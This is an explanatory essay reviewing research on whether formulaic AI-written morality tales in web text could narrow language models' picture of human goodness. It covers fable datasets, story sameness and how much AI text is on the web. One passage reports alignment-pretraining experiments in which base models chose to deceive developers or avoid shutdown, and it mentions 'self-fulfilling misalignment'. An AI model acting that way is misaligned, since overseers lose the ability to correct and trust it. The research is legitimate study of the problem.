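# Could formulaic synthetic morality tales in web text narrow AI models' picture of human goodness?

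## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in very large collections of writing, most of it from the web. People now post a lot of text written by these models on the web. One common example is the formulaic morality tale, a short story in which a good person faces a test, passes it and is rewarded, and someone states the lesson. Later models may train on these tales. The question is whether that could leave them with a narrow picture of human goodness, meaning narrow expectations about what decent people do and why. These expectations are visible in the stories a model writes and the judgements it gives.

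An invented example of the genre:

> Rain hammered the diner windows the night an old man in a torn coat counted out coins for soup and came up short. Maria had eleven dollars to last until Friday, but she paid. "Everyone deserves to eat," she said. Her manager laughed. The other customers looked away. The next morning a black car pulled up, and the old man stepped out in a fine suit and laid a key on the counter. "I own this building," he said. "I asked forty people for help. Only you saw me." The diner was hers. Maria wept. That night she told her children that kindness costs nothing, and that it always finds its way home.

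The story fits the whole pattern, including a lesson that contradicts the plot, since the soup did cost Maria something. Nobody has mixed motives, and the reader never has to work out who is good.

The next example, also invented, is an ordinary good act. Paul tells a meeting that a colleague lost a signed contract. On Monday he finds it in his own bag. He keeps quiet until Wednesday, partly from shame and partly because he is working out whether anyone would find out. Then he stops her in the corridor and apologises badly. She says it's fine, but is cold towards him for a week. Most people would recognise this as decent behaviour and could name something like it from their own lives. The story has no stranger in disguise and no reward, and Paul's motives are worse than his deed. Tales that follow the pattern leave out such acts, along with promises that people keep long after they have become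 a nuisance.

People wrote sentimental stories long before language models. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, uses the word "glurge" for inspirational, supposedly true stories that people share on social media to gain attention. Models have made such stories nearly free to produce. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, investigated a wave of flattering fictional Facebook posts about politicians, many of them heartwarming anecdotes. One reader commented "Lovely story, kind hearts" under a post with an AI-made picture.

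### How a model is trained

Training happens in stages, and one research project shows all of them on a small scale. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues built several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that determine what a model predicts.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the developer feeds the model a pretraining corpus, a very large body of mostly web text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that came next in the text a little more probable. Given "The waitress looked at the old man's coins and", an untrained model assigns about the same probability to every word in its vocabulary. A trained model assigns higher probabilities to words like "sighed", "smiled" or "paid", depending on the text it was trained on. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion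 tokens of web text, a token being a word or a piece of one. A morality tale in such a corpus usually carries no label marking it as fiction or as a good example, and the model is trained to predict it like any other text.

Midtraining is a later, smaller stage of the same training, on selected data. In this project it used 50 billion tokens, mostly from longer or higher-quality documents, with a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions mixed in. Because the stage is short, adding material that a developer particularly wants a model to absorb takes little compute.

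The result is a base model, which does little but continue text. Given the prompt "Was Maria right to pay?", it may answer or produce three more discussion questions, because questions like this often appear on school worksheets on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues first trained theirs on 2.15 million example conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is adjusted according to their scores. After post-training, the model answers the question about Maria with a polite verdict and reasons.

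An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that stands for a concept. As a model reads a sentence, each layer of its network turns the text into a long list of numbers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded these numbers while models read short scenarios about one moral concern, such as care for others. They averaged the numbers and subtracted the average for scenarios about other things. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity that roughly represents that concern. When they added such directions back into running models, the models' answers to a morality questionnaire shifted towards the matching value in a regular way in 68 of 70 cases, which is good reason to think that the models use these patterns. A linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in internal activity, serves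 a similar purpose. These tools matter here because a model's stated judgement can differ from its internal activity.

### The hypothesis in four links

The worry about morality tales is a causal chain:

1. The tales are alike, more so than stories by human authors.
2. Enough of them reach training data to matter.
3. Training on them changes what a model learns about people.
4. The change survives post-training and shows in the assistant's behaviour.

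All four have to hold. As an illustration, if each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%.

Language models have already written morality tales in large numbers. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) describes a collection of three million synthetic fables, meaning fables written by language models, that was produced to train other small models. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron reports on a project that generated five thousand novels as training material, and gives one practitioner's impression that without a borrowed plot a model's story "trends towards a homogenized and flavorless sloploaf". Collections like these are meant for training, whereas a tale on Facebook enters training data only if web crawlers collect it and developers' filters keep it. How many such tales get through is a separate question.

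The claim that tales change what a model learns about people is more contentious. A next-word predictor learns what follows in a given kind of text, so it could learn that men in torn coats turn out to be landlords in sentimental web stories without ever predicting this in a court transcript. The tales would then have taught it about a genre, not about people. But traits from stories can carry over to other settings. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants picked up a habit of the human characters in their training stories even when fewer than 2% of the stories showed it. The researchers planted that habit deliberately, in models that were already assistants, so the result makes it plausible that traits carry over but doesn't show that ordinary tales have this effect in pretraining.

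Whether the effects of synthetic text survive post-training depends on what the post-training consists of. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small open model that had been midtrained on 3,000 synthetic passages about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on 30 English test questions about animals. Training on general helpfulness examples lowered the score to 35.7%. After training on the same number of coding examples instead, the score was 65.2%, which was not a statistically significant change from the start. The test is small, and sympathy for animals may be a special case, because users seldom ask for it, as Seawell and colleagues point out, and training to please users works against it. It is less clear what in ordinary assistant training would weaken the effects of stories about kind waitresses.

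As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have traced the effect of synthetic tales about people from a pretraining corpus to the conduct of a finished assistant. The nearest is by Tice and colleagues, who added synthetic accounts of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. At about 1% of the training text, these accounts cut the rate at which base models chose the misaligned option in test scenarios, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for that model and 34% for the model trained without those accounts. The same design would suit morality tales, although these describe other people rather than the character the assistant will play. Each run took roughly 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, which may be one reason nobody has repeated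 the experiment with morality tales.

Earlier statements of the worry are mostly about AI too. Tice and colleagues take the phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" from Turner (2025) for the idea that if training text mostly depicts AI systems as treacherous, a model that has to play an AI may become treacherous. Aaron's project applies the idea in reverse, using wholesome fiction to try to produce a wholesome model. The follow-up, *Special Persona Training*, describes forty thousand stories about unfailingly benevolent beings and tentatively concludes that blunt, repetitive statements work better than varied fiction. If that holds up, it is useful to anyone who wants to instil a character, but it also adds to the worry about formulaic morality tales, because near-identical tales in bulk are blunt and repetitive and so might influence a model more than varied fiction would.

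### Four meanings of "narrow"

A model can be narrow in one sense and not in another, and a measurement of one sense says little about the rest.

Synthetic morality tales may cite fewer values. *Tales of Morality*, by Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues, compared stories that people and models wrote about the same images. The human stories were balanced across the moral foundations, a standard set of categories in moral psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), while the models' stories relied disproportionately on some of them. Value entropy measures how evenly moral reasons are spread across values. It is 2.3 bits when five values each supply a fifth of the reasons, and 1.1 bits when one value supplies 80% and the other four supply 5% each.

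A model's picture of human goodness may make people's motives too kind. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and who then reports them or keeps quiet. People asked to explain his choice named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of answers, depending on what he had done. Google's Gemma 4 12B named such a wish in at most 1%. But in a similar story about a doctor, the same model attributed less duty and less concern for others than people did to a man who stayed silent, so its account is more generous only when the person acts well. That generosity is defensible in conversation but a poor habit in a model that screens complaints or stands in for survey respondents.

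Narrowing may reduce goodness to dramatic gestures. A model could cite every value on the list and allow for mixed motives, but when asked for an example of a good person, still describe somebody who gives away a kidney or her last eleven dollars, and never mention an apology like Paul's. This sense of narrowing is the closest to the tale, and measurements of it seem scarce. Researchers could start by collecting a few hundred of a model's examples of decent conduct, counting how many involve strangers, large sacrifices or public recognition, and comparing the results with what people record in diaries.

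A model's picture of goodness may also lose cultural variety. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had models state the morals of stories in several languages. The models came close to the typical human answer, but the morals they gave varied much less across languages than people's did, and clustered on a smaller set of widely shared values. A test in English alone would miss this loss of variety.

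### The rival explanation

Narrowness in an assistant is not enough to show that the pretraining text caused it. The main rival explanation is that the base model can produce a wide range of moral views, and post-training then pushes it towards a single approved manner.

Post-training can turn a slight majority among the people who rate answers into near-unanimity in the model, even if the corpus favours neither side. A standard form of post-training maximises a reward while penalising drift from the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty on drift. Suppose a base model gives two readings of a story equal odds, and the reward favours one of them by just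 0.1. The favoured reading gets 73% of the probability when β is 10, and more than 99% when β is 50.

Dierking and colleagues also produced the effect experimentally. They used questions about everyday decisions where opposed cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable answers. They trained three models towards one side at a time. With simple example-based training, the models soon gave the favoured side's answer to nearly every new question, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. Later they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mainly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side. Training them only to identify it restored much of that ability. An assistant's narrow answers are therefore weak evidence about what pretraining taught it. However, the training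 in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) provides similar evidence. It trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas and rewarded the arguments that an automated judge preferred. Dilemmas from classical literature made the model's style more prescriptive, and synthetic dilemmas did so almost as strongly. The reward determined most of the style, while the source of the dilemmas reliably affected only how direct the answers were. Both kinds of dilemma were introduced during post-training, so the comparison does not show what millions of tales would do earlier in training.

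Some evidence goes against the rival explanation that post-training is responsible. If post-training had removed malice from a model's reading of other people, the base model should show a stronger internal signal for malice than the post-trained model. Wu and Shi found no stronger signal in the base version of Gemma 4 12B. This result covers one motive in one model, and it points to pretraining in general, so ordinary human writing could be responsible as easily as synthetic tales. Post-training also doesn't always act in the same direction. Across seven pairs of base models and assistants, Yu and colleagues found that every base model already distinguished all five moral foundations. Post-training then sharpened the representation of care in one Llama model and blurred all five foundations in one Qwen model. A model that can tell values apart may still not bring them up, so this doesn't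 settle how wide a range of reasons either model would give.

Both explanations could be true. If tales in the corpus moved the starting odds in the example above from 50:50 to 60:40, the same reward with β at 10 would raise the probability of the favoured reading to 80% instead of 73%. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train two base models on corpora that differ only in the tales and test them before any post-training, so that post-training could not explain a difference between them.

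## How synthetic moral stories are made and why they come out alike

The first step in the argument is that synthetic morality tales are more alike than stories by human authors. People produce these tales in two main ways. A researcher or company can use a program to fill in a story template millions of times, or a user can ask a chatbot for a heartwarming story and post the result. One team has documented the template method in detail. There is more research on stories requested from chatbots, but most of it covers stories of every kind rather than just morality tales.

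### Filling in a template

Story templates are older than language models. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) describes a fairy-tale program that the linguist Joseph Grimes developed in about 1960. It used the work of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who had reduced folktales to 31 steps, such as the hero leaving home or the villain being defeated. The program picked some of these steps at random, put them in order and turned them into simple English or Spanish with ready-made sentence patterns.

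*TF1-EN-3M*, the collection of three million fables, fixes the parts of the story in a similar way but leaves the sentences to a language model. Each fable has six slots: a character, a trait, a setting, a conflict, a resolution and a moral. Researchers compiled 100 options for each slot by hand from classical fables, common moral themes and their own additions. The characters include a fox and a woodcutter, the traits include "greedy" and "kind", and one of the morals is "Honesty is the best policy".

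To make one fable, a program draws an option for each of six slots and puts them into a prompt. The prompt calls for about 250 words in language that a child of four to seven can understand, with a vivid opening scene, characters identified by trait and role instead of by name, and an ending that makes "a clear connection to the moral". The program removes duplicate prompts, thins out pairs of conflict and moral that come up too often, and keeps the options in each slot about equally common. The researchers describe no check that the six parts fit together, so a model could have to write about a greedy fox that loses its food to a trick and learns to share, then connect that story to the moral that honesty is the best policy.

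The researchers had ten small open models write fables from 100 prompts each. Three other language models marked the fables from 1 to 10, and these marks were combined with automatic measures of the wording. Adherence to the template counted for 35% of a model's total, moral clarity for 20%, grammar for 20%, creativity for 10%, and word variety and readability for the remaining 15%. Moral clarity includes how explicit the lesson is, so a fable that left the reader unsure who was right would probably lose marks. All ten models got their lowest average mark for creativity. The marks are only a rough guide, because the judges' agreement on individual fables was little better than chance. The researchers chose Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Two other models had higher totals, but one of the judges classed 92% of Llama's test fables as right for the intended age group. Generating the collection of nearly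 a billion words cost $405.76.

Six slots with 100 options each allow 100⁶ combinations, or a trillion. The collection uses only about three million of them, so the program could easily avoid repeating a prompt. The lessons vary far less, because there are only 100 morals and each appears about 30,000 times. Each pairing of a conflict with a moral appears about 300 times, and each combination of conflict, resolution and moral about three times. Much of the trillion comes from the 100 characters and 100 settings, which give 10,000 versions of every plot without changing its lesson.

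The diversity scores mostly measure wording. In a sample of 10,000 fables, about 94.5% of the three-word sequences within a typical fable were distinct, so a fable seldom repeats itself, but it could still repeat another fable. To check for that, the researchers compared 440 fables pair by pair and found no near-duplicates. For each pair, they divided the number of words the two fables share by the number of distinct words across both. They report an average of 0.0007 and a maximum below 0.01.

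Those last figures can hardly be right for single words. A typical fable in the collection has about 325 words, of which roughly 147 (45%) are distinct. Two such fables with an overlap of 0.01 would share only three words, and almost any two English stories share more than that in "the", "a", "and", "to" and "was". Perhaps the comparison used longer sequences, or the code had a mistake. Even a correct word count would not detect the repetition that matters here, because stories can teach the same lesson in different words, as when a greedy fox learns to share in a forest and a greedy badger learns to share on a farm.

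Friendship is a theme in 83.0% of the sampled fables, wisdom in 62.9% and kindness in 61.7%, while humility appears in 26.3%. When the researchers read fables that contained words such as "steal" or "fight", they found that characters who stole or deceived "invariably face consequences". They acknowledge that the fables often follow well-worn patterns, and suggest adding some with ambiguous morals.

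The figure for friendship is surprisingly high for a template that uses each of 100 morals about equally often. Unless most of those morals concern friendship, the model must often have added it without being prompted to. So the template is probably not the only reason the stories are alike.

### Similar stories without a template

Stories also come out alike when nobody supplies a template. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one is "lighthouse", and the rest are occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian. Over half the stories featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter featured an Elias. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse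 Keeper's Secret". The other models came from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, so the pattern is not limited to one company.

Two stories about a man called Elias could still have quite different plots. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares whole narratives, using 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where some users post story ideas and others write the stories. Each prompt had two stories by people and two by each of ten models. A judge read one story and decided which of two others was closer to it in narrative. If a model keeps writing the same story, the judge will keep picking that model's other attempt.

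This happened with nearly all the larger models, whose other attempt won 80 to 90% of the time. When the first story was by a person, the other person's story won only 30.8% of the time, so a model's story was usually closer. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the models, especially the most capable ones, write something near the average of what people write. If human stories were points scattered randomly around a circle, with the models' stories bunched at the centre, a human story would be closer to the models' stories than to another human story about two times out of three.

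In the main comparison, GPT-5 broke each story down into abstract themes, actions and outcomes, and a second model measured how similar these were between stories. Thennal and Hatzel checked this method on 100 comparisons. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time. The stories were short, and the human ones all had at least 100 upvotes, so the result may not extend to novels or to the average amateur's stories.

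Thennal and Hatzel also tried some remedies, such as negative prompting. They showed each model the earlier stories for the same prompt, including those by other models in its group, and asked for a story as different as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but they remained far closer to other models' stories than to human ones.

Another remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. At 1.0 the model follows its own probabilities, and at lower values it favours the likeliest words more. Thennal and Hatzel varied it from 0.2 to 1.0 in three versions of OLMo 3 7B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. As the temperature rose, the share of times the model's other attempt won fell from 99.2% to 76.9% in the version trained only on example answers, but hardly changed in the versions with further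 training on preferences and rewards. Top-P, a setting that cuts off the least likely words, made no consistent difference in any version.

A likely reason is that preference training leaves very little probability on the alternatives. Suppose a model sampled at a temperature of 1.0 ends a story with a reconciliation 99 times in 100. Raising the temperature to 1.5, beyond the range in the experiment, would only lower this to about 95 or 96 times in 100, and would make its other word choices more erratic. Some training methods increase variety, but a person typing a prompt can't use them.

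### Where the sameness comes from

The obvious suspicion is that the training text is full of lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno checked this for OLMo 3, whose training data is public. They counted how often the name Elias occurs per million words:

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary English novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |
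| Stories written by the four models | 2,428 |

The name is more common in the post-training stories than in ordinary fiction, but the models use it about 46 times more often than it appears in those stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, just under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The share rises with each stage of post-training, from 3.0% of the stories used as example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

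Hamilton and Mimno suggest that many of the other stories contain copyrighted characters or adult material. If post-training teaches a model to avoid these, it may be left with harmless tales about lighthouse keepers. This is a guess, and to test it, researchers would have to retrain the model without the lighthouse stories or without the material it learns to avoid.

The finding partly supports and partly weakens the worry about morality tales. A small amount of text may have a large influence if later training happens to favour it. But how often something appears in the pretraining corpus is a poor guide to how often a finished assistant will write it, so counting morality tales on the web would not be enough to predict what an assistant will write about good people.

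Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, examined the effect of post-training more directly. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points and had a larger OLMo model write the rest. They did this with the base model and with versions from three successive stages of post-training, then compared the results with the endings the human authors wrote. A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence. These are the approximate shares for the *New Yorker* stories:

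| Emotion of the sentence | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did, and the finished model wrote far less. The pace at which a story moves between topics also became more even, with variation 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after training on example answers and 22% below after preference training. Variation in style from one story to the next fell from about six times the human level to about half of it. The finished model wrote in almost the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or an amateur one.

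Some of the change at the first step of the comparison may come from a difference in prompts, because the base model received only the story so far, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. The later steps don't have this problem. Li and colleagues also compared base models with finished assistants in three other model families, and found less surprise and conflict after post-training in all three.

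This supports the rival explanation that narrow output comes mainly from post-training, not the pretraining corpus, since the base model's stories are full of quarrels. However, people wrote most of OLMo 3's pretraining text, so we can't infer from this result what a corpus with many more synthetic tales would do. Post-training also reduced tension rather than simply making stories sweeter. Sentences expressing warmth or sadness stayed fairly stable after the first stage of post-training. Without tension, it is hard to write a convincing test of anyone's character.

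In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) suggest why training would have such effects. Kitsch is work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal, usually by evoking familiar emotions in a familiar form. Training on next-word prediction rewards common continuations, which favors conventional ways of telling a story. Training on human preferences then rewards whatever raters like, and they may well like kitsch.

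To test whether readers notice, Klinge and colleagues paired ten short stories that had done well in a writing competition with ten that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. They asked 101 people which story in a pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. People who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged writing chose the AI story as kitschier in 85.1% of their ratings, while those who took it to mean bad art did so in 31.8%. Across all participants, 67% of the ratings favoured the AI story for enjoyment. If the people whose ratings shape a model share this taste, preference training will push stories towards sentiment without anybody intending it. However, the experiment was small, with only ten pairs and one model, and although it shows that readers have this taste, it doesn't show that the taste caused the sameness.

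### Stated lessons and tidy endings

The studies so far show that stories by models resemble one another, but a morality tale is a particular kind of story, with a clearly good person and a stated lesson. The best evidence that models lean towards this pattern without being asked comes from *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 10,272 short stories from published books and had a model write a prompt from each. Five models then wrote stories from these prompts, bringing the total to 61,608. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 questions about the plot, characters and telling of every story, including its own. Its answers matched those of two human readers well on a small sample.

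| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| How explicit the themes or morals are (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Protagonist's own choice settles the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| Story ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |

The AI stories are closer on every row to the morality tale, in which a main character makes a clear choice, the choice resolves the conflict, and the narrator explains what it meant. Still, the narrator comments on the theme in half of the human stories, and over a third of the AI stories have a morally mixed protagonist.

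Two aspects of the study's design probably widen the gap. Russell and colleagues chose the features in the table because they separate human from AI stories especially well, so the table leaves out the many on which the two are similar. The prompts may also have encouraged the models to explain their stories' themes. The model that wrote the prompts was told to convey each story's theme, and in one it wrote that a case will change how a forensic scientist sees the living and the dead. A writer given the theme in advance is more likely to state it, and the human authors had no such prompt.

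The tidy plots can persist even when the prose style changes. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human from AI stories using only narrative features such as these. It scored 95.5 out of 100 on Gemini's stories. They then had Gemini rewrite 278 of its stories to remove clichés and overwrought prose, and the score fell only to 93.9. Editing the prose of a morality tale will probably leave its moral structure intact too.

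One of the story pairs Klinge and colleagues used shows how a model can add a lesson to a story. In the human original, a father whose drinking led to the loss of his child sits on a park bench with a bottle, with nobody left to go home to. GPT-4o summarised this story in a one-sentence premise about guilt, despair and a tragic loss. The premise doesn't hint at recovery, but the story GPT-4o then wrote from it ends with the father feeling "a flicker of resolve" and thinking he could honour his daughter by trying to change. Many readers would prefer this ending, and people do recover from such losses. But a reader who met hundreds of similar endings would learn, wrongly, that remorse reliably leads to reform.

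For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The plot was the same for nearly every country. The hero lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and fixes this by organising an event. In one Ghanaian story, young people have forgotten the old dances because of their smartphones, so the heroine holds a festival. The most frequent word across the collection was "heart".

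Stories about serious conflicts follow the same pattern. In one Palestinian story, soldiers drive villagers into a refugee camp. The heroine organises meetings, the community paints murals, and after years of protest there is a peace agreement and everyone goes home. The Norwegian stories add fjords and spirits, but a young woman still saves her village by bringing people together or by coming to terms with herself. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents with simple tricks, wins the princess and never thinks of going back.

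Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing a narrow picture of goodness. The good person in the standard plot respects her grandmother, reconciles her neighbours and stays where she is. The plot has little room for someone who does right by leaving a bad family, reporting a popular colleague or refusing to forgive. But all the stories come from one small model and one prompt, and Rettberg and Wigers read only some of them. They read closely for a few countries and sampled others, and found that the content began to repeat after about ten stories per country.

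### From similar plots to a narrow idea of goodness

Current methods very likely produce stories that are more alike than human stories. Studies found this with different models, prompts and measures. Models newer than those tested may write differently, but nothing here suggests that the problem goes away as models improve. Thennal and Hatzel found the opposite tendency, with the strongest models closest to a single average story. It is less certain whether the stories also share a narrow idea of goodness.

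Stories can have similar characters and settings but different moral content, or the other way round. A thousand stories about Elias in his lighthouse could each present a different moral situation. He might lie to a grieving widow, let a smuggler go, or keep the lamp lit for forty years because it is his job. The fables show the reverse, since the program can change the animals and settings endlessly but reuses the same 100 lessons.

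It is also hard to choose which human stories to use for comparison. Published short stories and prize-winning flash fiction are poor standards for a tale on Facebook because their authors try to avoid obvious lessons. Sentimental stories by people are the fairer comparison, and they are formulaic too. Rettberg and Wigers cite a newspaper analysis of 424 sentimental American television films from Hallmark, in which 40% of the heroines return to the small town where they grew up.

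Li and colleagues also found that the gap between human and model endings depends heavily on which human stories are used for comparison. Surprise, curiosity and conflict made up about 41% of sentences in the human endings from *The New Yorker*, but only 23% in those from StoryStar. In the finished model's endings, the share was roughly 17 to 20% whichever source it was continuing. If the human tales that synthetic ones replace were already like those on StoryStar, the replacement may mainly change the number of tales and have little effect on their variety.

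The more direct evidence on moral content is limited. A comparison by Rezapour and colleagues found that models' stories relied too heavily on some moral foundations, and *StoryScope* found more explicit morals and clearer heroes. Neither study covers what counts as a good act in the stories.

A better test would compare several hundred morality tales each by people and by models, matched for subject and length. Readers who don't know the source would record who receives help, what the helper gives up, why the helper acts, and whether a reward follows. If the synthetic tales varied less on these points, the first link in the argument would hold for how the tales portray goodness. If both sets were equally narrow, the concern would be the genre and its growing volume, not the use of language models to write it.

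The experiments also measure what models write by default, but people who post stories don't always accept the default. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompts and on how people access it and work with it. Somebody who asks for a story about a mechanic in Leeds who undercharges a rude customer will probably not get one about a lighthouse. So the tales on the web may be more varied than the ones in these experiments. But people who post for attention keep what gets a response, and if their audiences share the tastes of Klinge and colleagues' readers, the sentimental versions will spread furthest.

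## How much of this text reaches training data

The morality tales with the largest audiences are on social media, where web crawlers seldom reach them. Audience size is therefore a poor guide to how many of these stories a model will train on.

### The trade in heartwarming posts

In May 2026 Full Fact published an investigation of 11 Facebook pages that ran invented stories about British politicians, mostly with AI-made pictures. It recorded over 100 posts, which had drawn more than 380,000 reactions. In one, Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, and his partner buy a struggling shelter and rescue its 47 dogs. In another, the MP Rupert Lowe saves a Manchester café that fed him for free when he was an unknown writer. This is close to the plot of the diner story, but the benefactor is a real person. Full Fact found no link between the pages and the politicians or their parties. Its evidence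 of AI use is mostly about the pictures, so people may have written some of the texts.

The pages had names like "Britain Awakens", but ten of the 11 had at least one manager in Vietnam, according to Facebook's location data. Many pages posted links in the comments to outside websites, which often carried longer versions of the stories alongside adverts. Meta, which owns Facebook, also pays some pages for their posts, but Full Fact could not find out whether it had paid these. The pages had bought more than 60 adverts to attract British users. Martin Innes, a security researcher at Cardiff University, told Full Fact that such material used to take a reasonable amount of work and no longer does. When stories take so little work, a page owner can publish many and profit even if only a few spread. Meta removed the six pages that were still active, but it doesn't control the outside websites.

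The trade extends beyond politics. Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, examined a Facebook story about Lily, a girl whose late mother was a police officer. Lily bids $52.16, all her savings, for her mother's old police dog, although the price has passed $3,000. The dog runs to her, the other bidders give up, and the narrator explains that some bonds can't be measured in money. The story fits virtue, test, reward and lesson into about 200 words. One detection tool estimated a 75% chance that AI wrote it. A page that shared a video of the scene was run mostly from Kosovo.

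### From Facebook to a web archive

Much of the web text in training data comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies billions of public pages about once a month. Its crawler can't log in to sites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that it also misses sites that block crawlers, including many major social platforms, even where their posts are public. The archive may therefore miss a Facebook story with 40,000 reactions but include an unread one from an obscure website.

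The outside websites that Full Fact found are a more likely route into training data, because they are open to anyone and carry the longer versions. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) studied sites whose text is mostly machine-written, which seem to have a similar business model. Many of them share an owner, and they seem to earn money from one-off visits rather than from subscribers. Nobody appears to have checked whether Common Crawl includes the websites Full Fact found.

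Some social media text reaches training data through sources other than Common Crawl. Dolma, an open corpus of over three trillion tokens, includes text from Reddit. A company that owns a platform could also train on its users' posts, which a count based on Common Crawl would miss.

### How much of the crawled web is AI-written

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They used the Open Pangram detector to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or substantial AI editing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 35% did.

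The second figure is less reliable. The Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, says that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by people. Its results matched those of its developer's commercial detector on 96% of 62,370 pages.

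Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied only new sites, sampling English-language ones that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph from each page through a commercial AI-text detector if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites contained text that AI had written or helped to write.

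They also found that the score for positive sentiment averaged 0.70 on sites with AI text and 0.34 on the rest. Sites with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, averaging 0.070 against 0.053. A score of 1 would mean that two texts were practically identical, so both groups are still very varied, as expected of pages on unrelated subjects.

Cheerful web text isn't necessarily moralising, though. The sentiment classifier was trained on tweets and processed only the first 500 characters of each text, so an advert for roof repairs could score as high as a story about a kind waitress. He and Govindan found that sites written mostly by machine are more likely than other sites to sell goods and services, and sales copy may explain much of the difference in sentiment.

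Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style, although most of the Americans they surveyed expected both links. They had only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a weak effect, and the result for style leaned in the expected direction.

The largest audit is by Visokay and colleagues, who analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human text, and labelled test collections to estimate how often the detectors miss AI text. They then corrected for both errors.

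| Audit | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
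| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly machine-written text, January to July 2026 | 21% |

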